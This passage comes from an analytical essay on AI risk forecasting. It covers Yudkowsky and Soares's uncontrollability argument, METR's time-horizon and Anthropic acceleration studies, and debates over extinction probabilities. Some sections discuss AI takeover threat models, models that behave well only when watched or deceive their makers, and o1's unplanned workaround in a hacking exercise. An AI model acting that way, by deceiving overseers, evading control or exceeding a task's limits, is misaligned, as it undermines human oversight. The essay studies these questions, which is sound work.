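The ice cube comparison makes the argument look safer than it is, because we predict that ice will melt from long experience and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence must therefore rest on the steps of their argument, of which the second is probably the most disputed. Unlike evolution, developers have intentions and can inspect their results. They choose the training data, test the system and retrain it when they dislike its behaviour. Someone who thinks this keeps an AI's goals close to the intended ones can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can correct only the behaviour they see,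 and that a capable enough AI would know when to behave well.

### What leaving out the date gains

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs fewer premises than a forecast for a particular year. Carlsmith's calculation began with the chance that the technology becomes feasible by 2070 and the chance that people have strong reasons to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares can skip both because they ask only what happens if someone builds it. Their argument addresses roughly the same questions as Carlsmith's last four claims. His probabilities for those four multiply to about 10%, while Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their conclusion.

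Part of this gap comes from a difference in subject, since Carlsmith's systems have to outperform people at only some important tasks. The rest is a disagreement about danger that no forecast of dates could settle. Dropping premises also doesn't make the remaining ones true. If a reader gives each of the five steps a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 59% (0.9⁵). Yudkowsky would suspect the multiple-stage fallacy here, but the five steps can justify near-certainty only if the reader is nearly certain of each.

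An argument from mechanism can also hold even if its author is wrong about timing. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his reasoning about what such a machine could do didn't depend on the date, and AI Futures' models still use a version of that reasoning.

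Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if anybody builds superintelligence, and then raises their estimate that somebody will build it by 2040 from 30% to 60%. Their estimate of catastrophe by 2040 doubles from 27% to 54%, but the 90% stays the same. The drawback is that a mistake about timing doesn't test the claim about what superintelligence would do. The decades in which nobody built Good's machine gave no evidence about whether he was right about its effects.

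Finally, the argument covers more routes to disaster than one story can. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI named Sable that escapes its makers' control, but they present it as one possibility among many. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that he will lose without predicting the program's moves. If a biologist proved that the weapon in *AI 2027* could not work, that scenario would need a new ending, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would lose only one example of how disaster could happen.

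Chess has fixed rules, though, and the program can see the whole board. An AI trying to gain power in the real world would have to run experiments, build things and rely on people, all of which take time and leave traces. Critics who doubt the fourth step are usually thinking of these constraints, and they have less to examine in a general argument than in a detailed story. When Aschenbrenner compared a misaligned AI to China, for instance, he could ask what would keep it in check.

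### How METR measures a time horizon

Trend arguments have a firmer base in measurement. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems master each new test too quickly for any single test to show a long trend. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software jobs that take a person one second to research problems on which experts can usefully spend eight hours. It placed them all on one scale by recording how long skilled people needed.

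METR then has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simple way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. If k were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a skilled person three hours or less.

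By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, GPT-4 one of about five minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about 50 minutes in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. These times are how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish much faster. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in 12 hours, because the original tasks were tidy and self-contained, and a program could score them. METR rated how messy they were on a scale of 0 to 16, and the longer ones averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

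METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that share can't keep growing quickly once it is large.

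METR's time-horizon measure becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly all the tasks. Without some tasks that the model fails, METR can't determine the upper end of the curve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

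### How a trend becomes a date

A rising line on a graph doesn't give a date for anything. Someone has to choose a threshold and decide which part of the past to extend. Take a threshold of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8

At 89 days each, they take 338 days and end around January 2027. At 207 days each, close to METR's original seven months, they take 786 days and end around April 2028. Other thresholds give other dates:

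| Threshold | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | July 2026 | January 2027 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | April 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

The predicted date also depends on the starting point. The faster trend passed a working month (167 hours) in June 2026 if the true horizon in February 2026 was 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, but the slower trend won't reach a working month until December 2028 if the true horizon was 5 hours. METR's tasks can't measure a horizon of that length, so nobody could confirm the prediction without a new set of tasks.

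Some people have tried to get around this limit by using another measure. The post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* took the rise in benchmark scores between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, and converted it into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which implied a horizon of 87 hours. METR's test of an early version showed only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Both may be true, but the 87-hour figure depends on benchmark scores and time horizons continuing to rise together in a range where nobody had measured both.

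None of these thresholds is a catastrophe, and a trend can't show whether an AI that reaches one would be dangerous.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Public tests also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It did not test the unreleased models itself, and The Indian Express reported that Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data.

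The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

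The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. According to Brinsa, these gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's older models understated their ability, which would make the later rise look steeper.

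It was also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. By Anthropic's figures, its models' scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months' progress, but the less capable Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only one point above it. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off. The unreleased models made that argument much less plausible, and adding them raised an earlier Anthropic estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

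METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, if the pace had exactly doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also said that people were still doing the research with AI's assistance, and that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

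Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the two figures are compatible. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job would go about twice as fast:

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2

A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the experiment to run.

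The estimate applies to what METR called "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that these are tasks a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may have been slower. The time horizon has the same weakness, so the two measures don't correct each other. If companies train their models mainly on work that is easy to grade, both measures would overstate how fast AI is improving at everything else.

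Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought they were right. The company's stated reason is consistent with the danger METR described, but it also suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

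METR could say where its conclusions depended on hidden evidence, and it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate and its alternatives, which range from almost no acceleration to a near tripling. The 80% is much harder to assess, and anyone who repeats it is relying on METR's judgement.

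### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Without a bottleneck, AI's help with research could compound, as it can in AI Futures' models, and progress would then be much faster than after a single increase in pace. Suppose the pace has already doubled, and doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The next two years' worth would take 12 months, the following one six and the one after that three, so any amount of progress would take less than two years. If AI's help instead stayed at its present level, progress would continue at twice the old pace, and the first year of data would look the same in both cases.

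People soon turned METR's findings into dates. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a "naive extrapolation" in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads and concluded that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. Several forecasters also moved their dates closer. These specific predictions required a fit and a threshold that METR's public report doesn't contain.

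### What would count against "progress is fast"

Someone who says only that AI is improving quickly can always find a test that supports the claim. The claim becomes testable once it includes a measure, a rate and a period. If the old pace on Anthropic's index was 13.6 points a year, 1.9 times that is about 26 points a year. A rise of 26 points by October 2027 would support the claim that the faster pace has lasted, and a rise of 14 would suggest that it hasn't. This comparison works only if the benchmarks are still hard enough to separate good models from better ones, and many no longer are.

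Anthropic's safety policy includes a criterion of this kind, a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then.

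Even so, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold of two. The company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thought in November that Anthropic had crossed it, while the company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently" do so. A threshold of exactly two is hard to apply when the estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

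METR gave three reasons its estimate might be too high. The pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, causes other than AI may explain more of the change, and the gains may not extend beyond tasks that are easy to grade. New data could test each of these possibilities. The evidence also counts against forecasts of little acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

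However, slower progress would not necessarily change the conclusions people draw from the trend. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will fall, yet still gives a median of three years for the arrival of AGI. A slowdown can count against a trend argument only if its author has said beforehand how large a slowdown would change the conclusion.

### What would count against "it would be uncontrollable"

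Building a superintelligence with today's methods would decisively test Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If people remained alive and in charge for long enough afterwards, the argument would be wrong. Nobody who takes the argument seriously would want to run that test, so it matters whether any earlier observation could count against it.

Their claim partly answers this because it applies only to AI built with roughly today's techniques and understanding, so they don't think the problem is impossible to solve. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky thought that people who had a textbook of simple, working methods from a hundred years in the future could quickly build a safe superintelligence. He and Soares compare present research on the problem to alchemy in their book, so they would have to change their view if researchers developed something more like chemistry, such as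 a theory that let engineers predict an AI's goals before training it and that kept succeeding on new systems.

They give much less weight to good behaviour than to bad. A chatbot that is polite and helpful today can't take over the world, so in their view its conduct is little evidence of how an AI that could would behave. This reasoning has some merit. A bank learns little about a cashier's honesty from the days when the safe was locked. But by the same reasoning, bad behaviour in weak systems can't be strong evidence of danger.

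The rule behind this is that anyone who would count an observation in favour of their view must count its absence against it. Yudkowsky himself explained the rule in a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and it follows from the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to flawed arguments. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, and thinks there is an 80% chance that tests of current models will catch them deceiving their makers. If seeing the deception would raise their confidence to 92%, then not seeing it has to lower their confidence to 82%.

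Yudkowsky and Soares use current systems as examples. They describe how OpenAI's o1 model met a broken server during a hacking exercise and found an unplanned way to reach its goal. They take this as a sign that training for success produces persistence. If later models, trained even harder to succeed, reliably stopped and asked at such obstacles, that would be some evidence against the second step of the argument. The evidence would be weak if the models could tell they were being tested, and stronger if researchers could read their reasoning well enough to rule that out.

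The fifth step assumes that methods which control a weaker AI may fail on the first one that could defeat humanity. This is the hardest step to test in advance. Researchers can check whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next, and a long run of successes should make a sudden failure less likely. That record will reassure people who expect AI to improve gradually, but not those who expect a large jump in ability, because the record stops being relevant at the jump. So although the mechanism argument needs no date, how much anyone can learn before the critical moment depends partly on how fast AI is improving at that point.

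## The case against putting a probability on extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, but they are nearly certain of the outcome. Carlsmith, Christiano and LEAP's panelists all give percentages. Some critics think nobody is in a position to assign a probability, and even people who give one can sound doubtful about it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

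Some critics argue that a probability of AI extinction is invalid in principle. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found two speakers who held that a probability is valid only if the event has happened before and its mechanism is known. A commentator in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likewise thought that people in AI companies had no framework for such numbers, and compared their estimates to late-night dormitory talk.

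In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued against using these forecasts in public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they think such forecasts may help companies. They say that better evidence could in theory change their view, though they don't expect it to. When they reissued the essay in autumn 2026, they added a preface that endorses quantitative forecasting in general and accuses no forecaster of intending to mislead. They wanted policymakers to understand that no validated model or method produces these extinction probabilities.

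Narayanan and Kapoor set a strict standard for forecasts because governments have to justify what they do. A government that stops companies from releasing open AI models, for example, owes an explanation to everyone the restriction harms. A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction.

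### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. No class is uniquely correct, but choosing a different one might change the estimate by only about 20%. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. No country had left the euro before 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

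People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases indicates whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, and the estimate depends mostly on those two questions.

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to produce a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal examines more than 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period. The death tolls followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Extrapolating this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack within 50 years. Titotal advises against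 taking this figure seriously, because the data cover about three tenfold increases in deaths and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven tenfold increases that difference changes the result by a factor of about 30 billion (10^(7 × 1.5)).

Molly Hickman, of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends forecasts of unique events. On 15 December 2021, ten weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only repeatable events can have useful probabilities, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because they treat uniqueness as a matter of degree and wars have many precedents.

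Hickman's comparison with nuclear war is closer to the case of AI. She cites James Acton, who wrote that forecasting the use of nuclear weapons is about as hard as predicting a modern presidential election from results before 1804. He still thought forecasting was worth trying, partly because it makes people ask which events would raise the risk. That benefit doesn't depend on the resulting number being reliable, so it doesn't justify relying on the number.

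A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the AGI. Carlsmith's six claims fit together logically, but he used his own judgement to choose their probabilities.

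People who agree on a model can still reach very different estimates. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity would fail, and the results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

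### Numbers that rest on judgement

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. For example, participants suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might go into space for resources and leave people alone.

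The blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities for events that can't be repeated in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, although the second is far less likely. Percentages let a speaker express that difference. He also argues that giving a percentage doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. For example, someone can give heads a 50% chance whether they know a coin is fair or suspect it is biased without knowing which way. He thinks people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but should still state them.

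Alexander's main evidence comes from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. When they give an event a 17% chance, similar events happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader would do better to use their number than a guess. This defeats the broad claim that such probabilities are useless. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander, but his example helps explain their objection to extinction forecasts. The 17% deserves trust because many other forecasts of 17% have resolved, and nobody has a record like that for extinction. Policymakers face a further problem, because the same number can rest on good information or on none, and they can't tell which from the number alone.

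Hickman adds that words are a poor substitute for numbers. In one study, 23 NATO officers interpreted the same verbal expressions of probability in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But the experts could see that they disagreed with her only because she had given a number.

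Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch, including one of Hickman's. She imagined someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

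### How long a track record would have to be

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to past accuracy. For rare events, this takes a very long record. Suppose that each event on a list of independent questions truly has a 1% chance of happening. Anna says 1% every time and Ben says 0.1%. As with the panelist who believed 0.1% but stated 1%, the expected gap between the two Brier scores is only 0.000081 per question, this time in Anna's favour. The actual gap varies much more than that from one question to the next, because Ben does slightly better whenever an event doesn't happen and Anna does much better when one does. Its standard deviation is:

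2 × (0.01 − 0.001) × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00179

Over N questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.00179 ÷ √N. For Anna's expected advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, they need:

N = (2 × 0.00179 ÷ 0.000081)² ≈ 1,950

That is about 2,000 resolved questions, and the event would happen in about 20 of them. With only 100 questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens (0.99¹⁰⁰), in which case Ben gets the better score even though he is wrong by a factor of ten. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, about 1,100 questions are enough. The tournament's participants answered dozens of questions, and few of those were about events this rare.

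Narayanan and Kapoor give much larger numbers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

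Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. Because the forecasters answer different questions, luck in which questions they get outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, the calculation used for Anna and Ben would give about 120,000 with the Brier score. If, still on the same questions, every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,200 would be enough. The habit is therefore detectable in principle.

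Nobody has 1,200 independent questions that resemble human extinction. A long record of forecasting rare storms or election upsets would not fill the gap, because it is little evidence of skill at forecasting something so different. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The record would give us little reason to believe the prediction. The lack of a reference class is therefore a more serious problem than the scoring arithmetic.

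Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones than of extinction, because milestones are less rare and the forecasts resolve sooner. Hickman similarly argues that people who are constantly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss AI as hype. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the easiest milestones to define may not matter much. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two critics agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

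### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the usual estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters already worry about existential risk. Within the AI safety community, people can also show commitment to the cause by giving a high p(doom). There are also reasons to expect underestimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave these out because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI.

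Another of their reasons is less convincing. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a motive to answer high. Their best answer is the mean of the probabilities they are considering. A forecaster who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible should say about 5%, which is half the higher figure and 500 times the lower one. But the mean is also the right number for deciding how to bet, for the reason Bates's critic gave, so this isn't a bias in the ordinary sense.

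The way a question is asked can push estimates of extinction risk up or down. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave a median chance of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1-in-X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Asking for a percentage may encourage answers above 1%, and mentioning lightning may encourage tiny ones. At least one of the medians must be far off. Practised forecasters might be less easily swayed than these members of the public.

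People can also overestimate a probability because they don't want to seem overconfident. Titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked whether Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Alexander thinks someone with no knowledge at all should say 50%, which may look like the same mistake, but he adds that nobody is that ignorant about AI. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability. People disagree about how much to raise it from there, and no data settle the question.

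Multiplying steps can produce the opposite error, as Yudkowsky warned. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed six stages and a 50% chance of surviving each (0.5⁶ is 1.6%). Trump won the nomination, and Titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was overlooking how strongly success at one stage was correlated with success at the next.

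An early guess can also spread because people defer to it. Titotal describes how a prominent thinker's 5% could become the moderate position this way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports what may be a similar effect among language models. When 241 models from 33 developers were asked a question from the AI Impacts survey, their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100%. The models probably learned from many of the same articles quoting 10%, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

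### Whether better methods would help

Complaints about method are older than the term p(doom) is famous. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote that none of the existing estimates of human extinction rested on a rigorous method. When Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They rated ten methods, six of which are especially relevant to AI:

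| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy and communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Delphi study or similar | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network (a model of how probabilities affect one another) | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
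| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

A p(doom) from an interview belongs in the first row of the table. The method in the last row can hardly be used for AI, because it requires something like the models climate scientists use. Beard and colleagues recommended Delphi studies and suggested AI as a subject for them. They recognised that experts' skill at predicting an unprecedented catastrophe can't be measured, and that superforecasters are much less accurate when forecasting more than a year ahead. They still wanted numbers, because someone has to decide which dangers deserve attention first.

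In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to a review that rated methods for estimating such probabilities, Baum noted that the methods with the best results were also the hardest to use. He also separated the chance of an event from the chance that it is severe enough to count. The probability of nuclear war, for example, is little help in estimating the probability of extinction without a study of how survivors would cope. His most important point for policy was that a number matters only if it affects a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

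Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off but thought researchers were neglecting easy improvements. An hour of training in probability noticeably improves forecasts, and writing down one's reasoning takes little effort. They suspected that people avoided this to protect their reputations, because a clear argument is easier to attack.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett looked for methods in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They strongly recommended the Delphi technique but thought fault trees might be too simple by themselves, since an AI catastrophe would involve politics and economics as well as failing components. Better methods would give governments the explanations Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but without relevant cases or a tested theory, even a well-run Delphi study could produce an unreliable probability of extinction.

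### Véliz on prediction and power

Carissa Véliz's objection in *Prophecy* (2026) is partly about who makes predictions and why. She told Nigel Warburton in an interview that she uses the word "prophecy" to distinguish claims about the future from facts, which concern what has already happened. She writes, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". She argues that ancient oracles and modern technology companies both gain influence by persuading people that a particular future is coming.

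That is a good reason to ask what a forecaster stands to gain, but a forecast can serve someone's interests and still be accurate. Her argument that the forecasts vary too widely to tell us much about the world is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. She weakens it by judging the superforecasters' low figure to be more accurate, because that judgment requires some idea of what the risk is.

Véliz also thinks forecasts of doom can raise the risk. She told The Irish Times that frightened people may become paralysed, or hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. Beard and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which people who take a threat seriously do more to prevent it. Both effects are plausible, and either would make a forecast harder to judge afterwards, because people's reactions to it would have changed the risk.

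### Whether a government can do without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor end by advising governments to choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as "unnecessary" and likely to increase existential risk.

One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction is unnecessary. Somebody who put extinction at 20% would not call a restriction "unnecessary", so the word implies a lower figure, though the essay never states one. The same reader asked why policies should have to make sense if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Hickman asked similar questions, including how much restrictions would increase the risk. Unlike the forecasts about Ukraine or Alexander's defence of probability, these replies address the narrow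 claim directly, because refusing to restrict AI is also a policy.

The objection is weaker against the second half of their sentence. Someone can judge that a policy makes things worse without knowing how bad they already were, just as a doctor can know that a drug raises the risk of a stroke without knowing a patient's exact risk. But that judgement needs its own evidence, which the essay left for a later instalment.

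Another reader made a point that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. An astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, and then ask how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no such baseline, because there would be no AI without human activity, and companies work on controlling their systems anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. A p(doom) includes the effects of all this activity, so it doesn't show how much difference a particular law would make.

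Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining defence is political. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Véliz, who is just as sceptical of the numbers, offers a reply when she says that the people carrying most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. If she is right, allowing development to continue exposes people to risk on the basis of another controversial belief, that the danger is small enough to accept.

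Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking which interventions remain effective under many plausible assumptions, even when nobody can estimate the final probability precisely. The dispute over probabilities matters little for such interventions, or for the actions without a downside that Baum describes. Halting or slowing AI development has large drawbacks, and whether it is justified depends partly on how likely catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that no forecaster can supply a reliable figure, but a government that accepts or rejects a halt or slowdown still has to act on some view of the risk.

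## How dated predictions have fared

Forecasts of AI milestones resolve sooner than forecasts of extinction, and by late 2026 some of their deadlines had passed. *AI 2027* offers the most material to check, because it made many numerical predictions about 2025 and 2026 and its authors have graded it twice. The predictions that people have checked so far concern AI abilities, business and politics, and none concerns a catastrophe.

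### The authors' own grades

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI took until about October, or six months, so the pace was two divided by six, about 33%.

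AI Futures Project's headline figure was 65% of the predicted pace, which it calculated by averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaging the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher largely because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where companies mostly kept pace with the predictions. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged about 53%. AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because its members are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

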